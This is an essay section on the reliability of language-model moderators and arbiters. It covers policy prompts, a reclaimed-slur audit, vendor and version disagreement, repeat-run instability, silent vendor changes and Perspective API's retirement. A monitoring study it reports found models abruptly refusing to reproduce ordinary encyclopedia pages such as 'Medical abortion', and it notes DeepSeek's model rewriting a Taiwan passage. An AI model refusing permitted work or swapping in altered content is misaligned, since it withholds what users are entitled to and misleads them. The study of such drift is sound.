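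The rules may also change to suit the model. In the playlist test, rules with headings and bullet points gave the highest accuracy and wordy ones the lowest, so moderators have reason to prefer rules that are easy to apply over rules that leave room for judgment. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) worry about this especially for volunteer-run communities. Moderators there learn where a rule fails by applying it, and they lose that experience when a model applies it for them.

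### An audit with reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a hard test for written rules, because the same word can be a greeting or an attack depending on who says it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) is an audit that reused the 300 posts and took the majority view of the community raters as the right answer. It tested four systems built for moderation and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), with Perspective for comparison. Each had to decide whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. If a system could only flag a post as unsafe, Chance and Chang counted a flag as "derogatory".

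They began with what the vendors' policies said:

- LlamaGuard 3, from Meta, prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". Affectionate use within a group does neither, but the system still flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates.
- ShieldGemma, from Google, names racial slurs as a violation but allows positive references to a protected group. A reclaimed slur can be both.
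- Omni-Moderation, from OpenAI, defines hate and harassment and returns a score for each. The policy does not say what score should count as a violation.
- WildGuard, from AllenAI, has a category for toxic language and hate speech but no definition of it, and its output does not show which category a post fell into.

None of the systems agreed reliably with the community raters, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only with extra guidance in the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Systems built for moderation did no better overall than general-purpose models.

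The models agreed with the raters least about the n-word, where only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04. Chance and Chang conclude that these systems put a disproportionate burden on Black users. That may be right, but the raters also agreed with each other least about the n-word and most about the b-word, the same order as for the models. When people are nearly split, even an excellent judge will often differ from the majority, so part of the gap could come from disagreement among the raters. That could not explain WildGuard's result, because it flagged all the reclaimed posts, whichever word they contained.

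The models' reasons were often alike even when their rulings differed. Their explanations of reclaimed uses of the f-word mentioned LGBTQ people without prompting. Their explanations for the n-word referred to "communities" and "empowerment" but mostly did not name Black people until the prompt stressed group membership. A Black user who asked why a post came down might get a fluent explanation that left out race, the most relevant fact in the case.

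Chance and Chang then tried a second prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". The definitions improved the results of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. For ShieldGemma, they added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language was not a violation. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma's overall results improved because it had been flagging too many posts, but it would now miss more real abuse.

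The second prompt also changed the models' explanations, which had cited emojis, hashtags or a playful tone but now repeated words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie", "pride" and "low opinion". Chance and Chang take this as a sign that definitions change how a model justifies its ruling more than how it decides. Their best evidence is that "reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became one of the most typical words in explanations of *derogatory* rulings. But their word counts don't detect negation, so some of those explanations may sensibly have described a use as "not reclamatory".

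The community raters had answered on the assumption that the author belonged to the group, but only the second prompt included this assumption. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from asking the models the same question as the raters, rather than from the definitions.

Chance and Chang treated the policies of LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard as fixed, so they did not give either model a second prompt. But Neumann and colleagues describe Meta's Llama Guard as taking a list of harm categories as input, so a deployer may have more control over its policy than the audit suggests.

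The models are also old by late-2026 standards. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the audit used small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Newer models might well be much better at recognising tone and in-group language. But a better model would still lack information about who wrote a post unless someone supplied it, and moderation tools often receive only the text.

### How the vendor's standard gets back in

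No set of written rules covers every case. A rule such as "Remove insults that are meant to hurt" does not settle whether teasing a friend about his weight is an insult, or what to do when the friend laughs and a stranger complains. A moderator fills such gaps from years of experience on the forum, whereas a model relies on its training, which includes the text it learned from and the vendor's later efforts to shape its behaviour.

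*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies showing that human raters' biases reflect their backgrounds and group membership, while models' biases come from their training data and the goals that vendors train them toward. Different models also often disagree about the same content, which suggests that the written rules alone don't determine the result. Other studies in the review found that changing the definition of hate speech could change a model's rulings substantially. But law, platform policy and research have no single accepted definition of "hate speech", so a forum that bans it without defining it leaves the definition to the model.

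The vendor can also overrule the forum directly. Neumann and colleagues explain that language models give the vendor's instructions priority over the deployer's, and the deployer's priority over the user's. If the vendor's instructions treat every slur as harmful, a forum's rule allowing reclaimed ones may have no effect, and the moderators may never find out why. This argument is based on how the models work, and Neumann and colleagues did not test it on moderation cases. It applies less to a model with published weights, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, because a forum could run its own copy without any extra instructions from the vendor, although the vendor would still have trained the model.

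A forum can narrow the gaps by adding detail to its written rules. In the test by Palla and colleagues, accuracy generally rose as they added facts and examples to the rules, although some categories gained more than others. The forum could include a dozen past comments with its moderators' decisions, including a few affectionate insults they allowed. These examples would give the model some of the local judgment that Jigsaw's raters lacked.

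Girón and colleagues propose splitting the judgment into ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text targets a protected group and whether it is derogatory or hostile. A language model answers the questions, and a simple decision tree combines the answers into a ruling, so anyone can see which answers led to it. This method was usually less accurate than a specially trained classifier on the kind of data the classifier had trained on, but it held up better on other data.

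A member who lost under this system could point to the exact answer he disputed. But the tree learns from examples that people have labelled how to combine the answers, so the choice of raters matters again. The ruling on the affectionate swear word would probably depend on the question about hostility, which the model would have to answer without knowing that the two men are friends.

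## Would another model, or the next version, rule the same way?

A forum that replaces Perspective with a language model has to choose which one, and one model might allow the affectionate swear word while another removes it. The vendor could also release a new version that rules differently. Even if the forum kept the same version, a second run or a small edit to the policy prompt might reverse the ruling. The member would have reason to object each time, because neither his comment nor the standard the forum meant to apply would have changed. A forum that wants steadier rulings needs to know how much of the variation comes from each cause.

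### Seven systems, the same sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested how much vendors' systems differ. They generated over 1.3 million English sentences from templates. Most combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, and many added a call to exclude or harm the group. They then scored the sentences with moderation classifiers from OpenAI and Mistral, four general-purpose language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Perspective. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's classifier.

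Part of that gap may come from the scales. Perspective's score predicts readers' reactions, while Mistral's classifier reports its confidence that a text contains prohibited speech. A system that scores everything higher can still reach the same rulings if its threshold is higher too. Fasching and Lelkes infer that Mistral's classifier flags text above 0.629 and OpenAI's above about 0.40. But different scales cannot explain why the systems change places from one group to another, as they do in these average scores for the same hateful phrases:

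| System | About "woke people" | About Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's classifier | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's classifier gave attacks on "woke people" the lowest score of any system, but its score for the same attacks on Christians was well above that of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. A forum could not make the classifier match GPT-4o by changing one threshold, because the threshold would have to be lower for attacks on "woke people" and higher for attacks on Christians.

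The systems differed even more over praise that contained a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude's scores ran from 0.855 to 0.998 and those of OpenAI's classifier from 0.018 to 0.142. Whether a slur is harmful in itself or only in a hostile sentence is a contested value judgment. Each vendor makes that judgment, through training, for every forum that uses its system unmodified. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Lelkes calls technology companies the "de facto arbiters of what speech is permissible".

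Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech, so their results show each vendor's default standard. The models might disagree less if a forum gave them its own rules. The test sentences are also artificial, and vendors have since replaced or begun to retire most of the systems.

Smaller comparisons from 2026 suggest that written rules do help models agree. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, and they usually chose the same label. Their disagreements often resembled ordinary legal disputes about interpretation, with each model relying on a different part of the policy. Gemma 4 labelled some posts rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen3.5 considered them safe and cited the exceptions. When two of the researchers judged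 the disagreements, the model they preferred depended on the type of disagreement.

Adding past decisions to the rules doesn't guarantee agreement either. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary language but return only a choice, a probability or a score. In some tests, both received the same rules and the five most similar past cases. The past cases generally helped Jev identify which rule a post had broken. They often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it better at telling violations from acceptable posts. A forum that gave Laya its moderators' old decisions could become stricter or laxer by accident.

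Models also differ on disputes that are mostly about facts. On Polymarket, people bet on real-world events, and holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the outcome when someone disputes it. One market, with over $200 million in bets, asked whether the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit by the end of June 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and the token holders voted "No" amid complaints about the voters. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models with web search on 259 disputed markets. The models matched the vote in 71% to 90% of cases. The best three were within two percentage points of each other, but they may have matched the vote on different markets. The suit market also shows that the vote is a doubtful standard of correctness.

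### 99 claims against a crypto exchange

Kleros runs an online platform where randomly selected members of the public decide disputes, including some customer claims against Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a 2026 experiment in which Kleros researchers gave language models 99 of these claims and the same decision rules the human jurors received. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in 3 cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the jurors' result.

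The researchers then ran the same claims through the next version, Opus 4.8. The two versions agreed on 88 of the 99 claims. Of the 11 rulings that changed, ten switched from the consumer to the company and one went the other way. The consumer won 5 claims under Opus 4.8, a total closer to ChatGPT's than to the previous version's.

If neither version favoured the company more than the other, chance would produce a split this uneven in about one in 85 experiments, according to an exact sign test. Under that assumption, each of the 11 changed rulings was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, which gives 2,048 equally likely outcomes. In one of them no change favours the consumer, and in 11 exactly one does, so 12 outcomes are at least this good for the company. Counting results equally lopsided in the consumer's favour doubles that to 24 of the 2,048, a probability of about 0.012.

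The same test can compare the two vendors, although the article doesn't say how many of ChatGPT's 3 consumer wins were also among Claude's 14. If all 3 were, the models disagreed on 11 claims, and Claude ruled for the consumer in every one. If none were, they disagreed on 17, and Claude ruled for the consumer in 14 of them. The probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance is about 0.001 in the first case and 0.013 in the second, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Upgrading Claude changed 11 rulings and switching to ChatGPT would have changed between 11 and 17, so on these claims a new version could matter about as much as a new vendor.

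One disputed card charge shows what changed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A customer challenged a payment of about $60 on a Lemon card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no authentication evidence linking the charge to him. Opus 4.7 treated this as strong initial evidence of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove his claim and had not done so. The charge had gone to a legitimate payment processor, which Opus 4.8 treated as a sign of a data breach elsewhere.

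The two versions differ on who loses when neither side can prove what happened. Opus 4.8 also interpreted ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour, whereas under consumer law in many countries they are interpreted against the company that wrote them. The Kleros researchers call the newer approach stricter and more consistent, and it might well be easier to predict. But if Lemon had been using Claude to decide real claims, the upgrade would have had the effect of changing the rules of evidence, even though nobody at Lemon or Kleros had decided to change them.

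This account of the shift relies on the models' written reasons, which may not reveal how they reached their rulings. Chance and Chang faced the same problem when a new prompt gave their models new vocabulary for justifying decisions. The count of ten changes against one is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the written reasons.

The experiment has other weaknesses. All 99 claims concern one company, and if several of the changed rulings depended on the same contract term, they are not really independent. The chief executive of Kleros, its director of research and a member of its supervisory board wrote the article, which recommends panels of models, an idea close to Kleros's business. They have made the data available, so others can check the results.

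They also report no second run of Opus 4.7 on the same claims, so nobody can tell how many of the 11 changes came from the new version. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which borrows methods from wargaming to improve grading by AI judges, calls the number of outcomes that change when a run is simply repeated the "noise floor", and measures the effect of switching models against it. Two runs of an unchanged model should differ in both directions about equally often, so noise could account for some of the changes but would rarely produce ten in one direction and one in the other.

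The stricter reading may be part of a trend. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models on moral dilemmas and found that newer releases from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were generally less willing to choose the rule-breaking action. Most models became more willing when the scenario gave them a reason, such as better consequences or a personal relationship. If a forum upgraded its model, the new version might judge swearing more strictly by default but still be more lenient if told that the two members are old friends.

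Rulings can shift even when the model's name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) sent identical moral questions to Claude models two to four weeks apart, and 97.5% to 98.8% of the answers matched. For a GPT model, only 85.6% matched after a few days. The study also detected changes in behaviour under an unchanged model name and found no notice of them from the vendor. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also found undocumented changes in how models handled particular topics.

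A forum could watch for such changes by running the same few dozen old comments through the model every week. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used this method for essay grading. Because the vendor could redirect several of the model names to a different version, the study had every model grade the same 12 essays at its start, middle and end. Pinning the version would also have prevented the switch from Opus 4.7 to 4.8, but it doesn't make one version give the same answer every time.

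### Asking the same model twice

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it chooses a candidate other than the most likely one. *Judge AI* (2026), in which GPT decides an appeal at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, says the setting ranges from 0 to 2 for that model and is normally 1. At 0, the model should always choose the most likely candidate, so the same input should produce the same answer.

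A temperature of 0 reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the setting from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one small OpenAI model, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for another. A likely reason is that vendors process many customers' requests together on many machines, which can change the order in which numbers are added. Computers round long decimals, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two candidate words are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks and the reasoning that follows, so a member could lose because of how busy the vendor's servers were.

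Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models give the same answer when asked repeatedly about the same two-party dispute. They took 500 decisions of United States appeals courts in which one of three judges had dissented. They had a model summarize the facts and the best arguments on both sides of each case, then asked each of three other models 20 times, at temperature 0, which party should win. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A single differing answer in 20 was enough for a case to count as inconsistent, so the chance that a second run would reverse the first is much lower than these figures.

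A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound reasoning in any of them; the model had weighed the arguments differently each time. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a ruling's reasons to make it legitimate. The losing party may receive a sensible explanation even though the model would have written an equally sensible one for the other side a minute later.

These are old models, and some newer ones are far steadier. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models judge the same chatbot answers ten times, with the version fixed and the temperature at 0. On one standard test, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on only 0.13% of comparisons, while two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9%. On another test, two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 9.7%. Most of Gemini's verdicts never changed, but on the 12.5% that did, two runs disagreed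 about 40% of the time.

Despite this, the totals hardly changed. Gemini's ten runs all produced the same five top-ranked chatbots, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. A forum's statistics could look equally reassuring if the model removed the same share of comments every week, even though some of the members who lost would have won on another run.

Recent, more capable models can still give very different answers when they repeat a complicated decision. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had two of them grade each piece of scientific work by AI agents four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 57.7%, though Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent on the individual criteria. A submission had to meet every criterion at a stage to pass it, so one changed answer could change the grade. Astra's overall grades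 were also consistent partly because it graded harshly, letting no submission past the second stage.

Splitting a judgment into ten yes-or-no questions, as Girón and colleagues propose, could cause the same trouble in moderation rulings. If each answer had a 95% chance of repeating, independently of the others, all ten would repeat only about 60% of the time. Many of these changes would not affect the ruling, but the member could see its stated grounds change from one run to the next.

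Models' verdicts are usually least stable in hard cases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how consistently 16 models repeated their verdicts, with 1 as a perfect score. The average fell from 0.943 to 0.911 on a harder test, though Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such drop. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine models on borderline examples of toxicity, unsafe content and other disputed categories. The models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the question, added a string of random characters or swapped the order of two arguments.

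*Jagged Judges* also looked for early signs that a model would abandon its verdict when challenged. The best predictor was how evenly the nine models had initially split, which worked better than checking whether a single model repeated its own answer. Huang's plan to send hard cases to human moderators lacked a reliable way to identify those cases. To find them, a forum could run each comment through several models and have a person review the ones the models disagree on.

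### The same case in other words

Palla and colleagues found that changing the punctuation of a policy changed some rulings, but a repeat with the original punctuation might have changed some too. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated the two effects. They asked 25 models the same question twice in one wording and twice in another, then subtracted the disagreement between answers to the same wording from the disagreement between answers to different wordings. Rewording reduced agreement in all four kinds of task, and by a practically important amount in two. The effect was largest when a model had to rate a text from 1 to 5. Rewording should therefore affect a forum's results more if it asks for a severity rating than if it asks whether a comment broke a rule.

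The way someone tells the story can matter much more. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel and ask readers who was in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 of these quarrels, then altered the text. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, within the 4% to 13% that changed when the models got the same text again. Retelling the quarrel in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang, changed 24.3%. Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the most likely to change.

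The layout of the instructions had an even larger effect. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, and moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt, produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a version with no instructions, the verdicts from all three versions matched in 35.7% of cases. That figure probably overstates the problem, since another model sorted the free-form replies into five verdicts, and two people who sorted a sample agreed on only 66%. Some changes in verdict also left the narrator just as blameworthy as before. Even so, a programmer might make these layout choices in an afternoon without considering that they could affect who wins.

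A model's settings can also change its ruling. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared each model's quick answers with the answers it gave after reasoning. Reasoning changed 1% of moral verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for Qwen3.5.

A conventional classifier such as Perspective avoids most of these problems, because it has no prompt to reword and gives the same text the same score until the vendor retrains it. But its rulings can still depend on chance during training. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) studies predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate classifiers disagree about individual posts because of incidental choices such as the random number used to start training. Two classifiers that are each right about 90 posts out of 100 can disagree on as many as 20 if they make different mistakes. The vendor releases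 only one of them. If the other would have kept the member's comment up, accuracy is no reason for him to accept the released classifier's ruling over the other's, and running the released classifier again won't show that the two disagree.

### Human judges vary too

People seem to be less consistent than models when applying clear legal rules, so this evidence counts for little against using models in such cases. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compared models with human judges on a case about an accident. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with each other in every run, regardless of which court heard the case, where the accident happened or which side deserved more sympathy. Two weaker models, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, followed the law 79% and 75% of the time, which was still more often than the judges did. A party with a good case under a clear rule might reasonably prefer GPT-5 to a randomly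 chosen judge.

Judges also often disagree about hard cases. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme counted about 13,000 appeals court decisions since 1950 that would have suited their test, all decided by two votes to one. In such a split, only one of the three possible pairs of judges (33%) agrees. On the 500 cases they used, pairs of models agreed 70% to 79% of the time. The comparison favors the models, because the researchers picked cases on which judges had split. But it does show that models disagree with each other on such cases no more than litigants have long tolerated from judges.

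Moderators have the same difficulty. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, stresses that disagreement is often inherent in the material rather than an error. It also finds that contested cases are harder for models, so giving those cases to a model would not remove the difficulty.

There is less evidence on how often one person changes her own mind. *Jagged Judges* did not test people under the same conditions, so it does not show whether 2% to 9% is better or worse than a moderator would do if she judged the same comment on Monday and again on Friday. A model's consistency is at least easy to test. A forum can run the model ten times on the same comments before relying on it and learn which rulings are close. Testing moderators this way would be expensive, and they would find it somewhat insulting.

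Even if a model were as consistent as human judges, its rulings would not be as legitimate as theirs. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court permanently removed him from the bench. Accuracy can't have been the whole objection, since Gemini 1.5 sided with the actual winner in 46% of the 500 appeals, and a coin toss would have been right about 50% of the time. The parents were entitled to a decision that depended on something about their case. Two judges who weigh the same arguments differently both meet that standard, and each has to defend her view, but a model that changes its ruling because of a rounding error doesn't meet it, even if its written reasons are excellent.

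Repeated runs of one model are also no substitute for several judges. *Silicon Formalism* reports the concern that each run is only a statistical variation on the same model, without the distinct perspective another judge would bring. If the model puts the burden of proof on the wrong party, running it 20 times will mostly repeat the mistake.

### When one model decides everywhere

A vendor that eliminated all this variation would create a different problem. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions become a serious wrong when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built from the same data, and the same person is misjudged every time. They call such a system an "algorithmic leviathan". A single arbitrary decision is usually less serious, they argue, because the person can try elsewhere. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness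 in Content Moderation* applies the idea to platforms, where a few models may judge the speech of billions of people.

Suppose someone belongs to ten forums and posts the same harmless joke on each. If each forum has its own moderator, and each moderator has an independent 10% chance of wrongly removing the joke, he will lose it on one forum on average, and the chance of losing it on all ten is one in ten billion. If all ten forums use the same classifier, and it wrongly flags 10% of such jokes, the average is still one removal, but he has a 10% chance of losing the joke everywhere. The classifier is as accurate as the moderators and perfectly consistent, but if it misreads the way someone talks, it does so on every forum.

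Consistency therefore matters more within one forum than across forums. Two members of the same forum who post the same joke can fairly expect the same ruling, but members of different forums can't if one community has chosen to be gentler. Neither community, however, chose the differences that come from a random seed or a new release.

Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness so that the same people don't lose everywhere. This could work for employers sorting job applications, since a rejected applicant may do better with the next employer. It suits disputes badly because a party usually gets one ruling, and a forum that admitted to drawing lots would face the same objection as Judge Shull's coin toss. Spreading decisions across different vendors' models could also keep the same people from losing everywhere, without drawing lots, but only if the models make different mistakes.

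The evidence suggests that models share many of their errors. On the 500 appeals, each model matched the court's decision only about half the time. If their errors had been independent, any two models would have agreed on about half the cases, instead of 70% to 79%. The model-written summaries may have tilted some cases toward one side, which would explain part of the agreement, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also suggest that vendors train on similar legal texts. In Chance and Chang's audit, systems from several vendors all did badly at recognising reclaimed uses of the n-word. A Black user who moved to a forum with a different vendor's model might well have the same post removed again.

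## What happens when the vendor changes the model's values or withdraws it?

Even if a forum tests a model and finds its rulings consistent, they can change later because the vendor can alter the model at any time. Vendor value drift is a change over time in the standards that a vendor's model applies, whether or not the vendor announces it. The cause may be mundane, such as an attempt to cut running costs, or political, such as a new government or an annoyed owner. The model can then accept a comment in May and reject the same comment in July, even though the forum hasn't changed its rules.

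### What version pinning stops

Pinning one exact version protects a forum from only some of the changes a vendor can make:

| Change | What the vendor does | Does pinning stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers | Yes, if the vendor leaves the old version alone |
| Rerouting | Sends requests to another model under the same name | Yes, if requests name an exact version, which chatbot users usually can't do |
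| New system prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's text | No |
| New filter | Adds a separate classifier that blocks some requests or answers | No |
| Retirement | Switches the model off | No |

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine vendors disclose about such changes. All nine give their versions dates or numbers, but only five document a way to pin a specific version. Many customers instead use a shorter name, which the vendor can point to a newer model at any time. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service for nineteen months while it put out ten releases under that name. A forum that used the name throughout would have had its moderating model replaced repeatedly without changing its own settings.

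A forum that pins a model version must also trust the vendor, because none of the nine vendors gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one the vendor tested and described. The company that runs a model may also not be the one that made it. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own service does not, so two forums that pin the same version of GPT could get different rulings.

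A vendor can even reroute requests to another company's model. In October 2026, Elon Musk said Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 along with other companies' models, according to *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026). Musk announced that change, but a vendor could make a similar one without announcing it.

Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes to a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent short requests to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. It identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run by hosting companies for their customers. One host replied that it makes changes regularly and could not share details. Many services hide these probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change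 Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead uses inputs for which the model rates different answers as almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model then shows up in its answers. Neither method shows whether a change affects a forum's rulings.

### 421 social issues, every two weeks

Someone has to keep testing a model on contested subjects to find out whether its treatment of them is changing. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes AI Watchman, a system that did this in the summer of 2025. Its designers matched 421 social issues, mostly from the Pew Research Center's list of research topics, to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Every two weeks, AI Watchman asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model to repeat each page and recorded the refusals. It also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation classifier every week. Average refusal rates ranged from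 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

The averages hid some abrupt changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20%. It now declined to repeat the page "Medical abortion", for example, because of its "detailed medical instructions or dosages". GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion reached 30% about a week later.

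Texas legislators passed a bill against mailing abortion pills that same week, and ceasefire talks over Gaza had been in the news in August. OpenAI may have been reacting to these events, but the study did not establish a cause. GPT-5 and the moderation classifier did not become stricter about Israel, which would be odd if OpenAI had changed a company-wide policy.

The changes also involve small numbers, and GPT-5's 20% jump on abortion came from just two pages. GPT-4.1 had not refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular tests, but when the researchers ran it another 100 times, the model refused it 75 times. Researchers who take a single reading every two weeks can therefore miss a change or mistake chance variation for one. After these repeats, the researchers concluded that refusals on abortion probably had increased.

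AI Watchman measured how often models refused to copy out encyclopedia text, which is a very different task from ruling between two parties. A model could become more reluctant to discuss Israel without favouring either side in a dispute about it, or could change which side it favours without refusing anything. DeepSeek's model sometimes replaced a passage about Taiwan with a statement that the island is an "inalienable part of China", which AI Watchman did not count in its refusal rate. Refusals could still affect a forum indirectly. If the forum's software holds every post the model declines to rule on, a jump in refusals about Israel would leave more posts about Israel waiting for a moderator.

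### The retraining and closure of Perspective API

Drift in Perspective is better documented, because researchers had saved its old scores. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored about 100,000 sentences that an earlier version had scored by September 2020. About 25,000 of them had originally scored in the top quarter of the scale, from 0.75 to 1, but only 5,228 did in February 2023. A forum that had kept its threshold at 0.75 since 2020 would have become more lenient without deciding to.

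Its removals probably changed less than these figures suggest. Those 25,000 sentences were in the collection because the old version had scored them high. Any new version that made different mistakes would score many of them lower, even if it was no more lenient toward ordinary comments. The rescoring also can't show whether the new scores were worse, because some of the sentences may never have deserved a high score.

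Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it could not notify users of every one. Unannounced updates caused problems even within a few months. HELM, a public ranking of language models, had used Perspective to score 37 models as each was added, so it compared models scored by different standards. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

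Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective to identify the problems caused by relying on it. Researchers tested how well it detected abuse in 83 of the papers, and used it to measure online discussion in 50, to evaluate language models in 61 and to filter their training text in 29. Some drew conclusions the tool could not support, for example by treating a toxicity score as a measure of political incivility. Results from different years were not comparable. Researchers could show that Perspective flagged African American English too often, but couldn't trace the cause without records of the raters.

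Using one tool for so many jobs also hid its errors. If developers filter a model's training text with Perspective and then grade the model with Perspective, the grade won't show what the filter wrongly removed. Google and DeepMind have both reported filtering training text with Perspective. A forum that replaces Perspective with a language model may therefore still apply some of Perspective's standard without knowing it.

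The review is about research, so some of its findings may not apply to forums. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that Jigsaw published more about its classifier than its competitors did about theirs, which makes the classifier's faults unusually visible.

Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests for Perspective after February 2026, ahead of the tool's shutdown on December 31. It says that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It leaves migration to its users, though it mentions that other tools have taken inspiration from Perspective. On the support page for Discourse's forum plugin, one user complained that Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough for his community. Someone replied that he was several versions behind and should try the current one. Upgrading was sensible advice about quality, but a forum that always upgrades will never have a fixed standard.

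Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, and they ask Jigsaw to release the models and rating guidelines. A vendor that loses interest in a tool can also give it to another organization, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons.

### Pressure from governments

Chinese law requires AI companies to make sure generated content reflects "core socialist values". DeepSeek's model refused about 31% of AI Watchman's pages on subjects sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. If a forum for Chinese exiles used DeepSeek's own service to settle disputes, it would import part of the standard its members had left the country to escape.

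Pressure in the United States has been less direct. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* notes that OpenAI changed its moderation policies in February 2025 to prioritise "intellectual freedom", shortly after Donald Trump's administration took office. The timing doesn't prove that one led to the other. In July 2025, the administration announced a policy of contracting only for language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". The policy covers federal purchases, so no forum has to follow it. But a vendor that sells much the same model to everyone has a reason to train it to suit such a large customer, and the forum would then be using a model trained that way.

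Whether a model is "ideologically neutral" is also a value judgment that people dispute. Someone has to decide whether a neutral model would treat a reclaimed slur as an insult, and people who disagree about the slur will probably disagree about what is neutral. A vendor that wants to keep its federal contracts has to care most about the government's answer.

### Settling arguments with Grok

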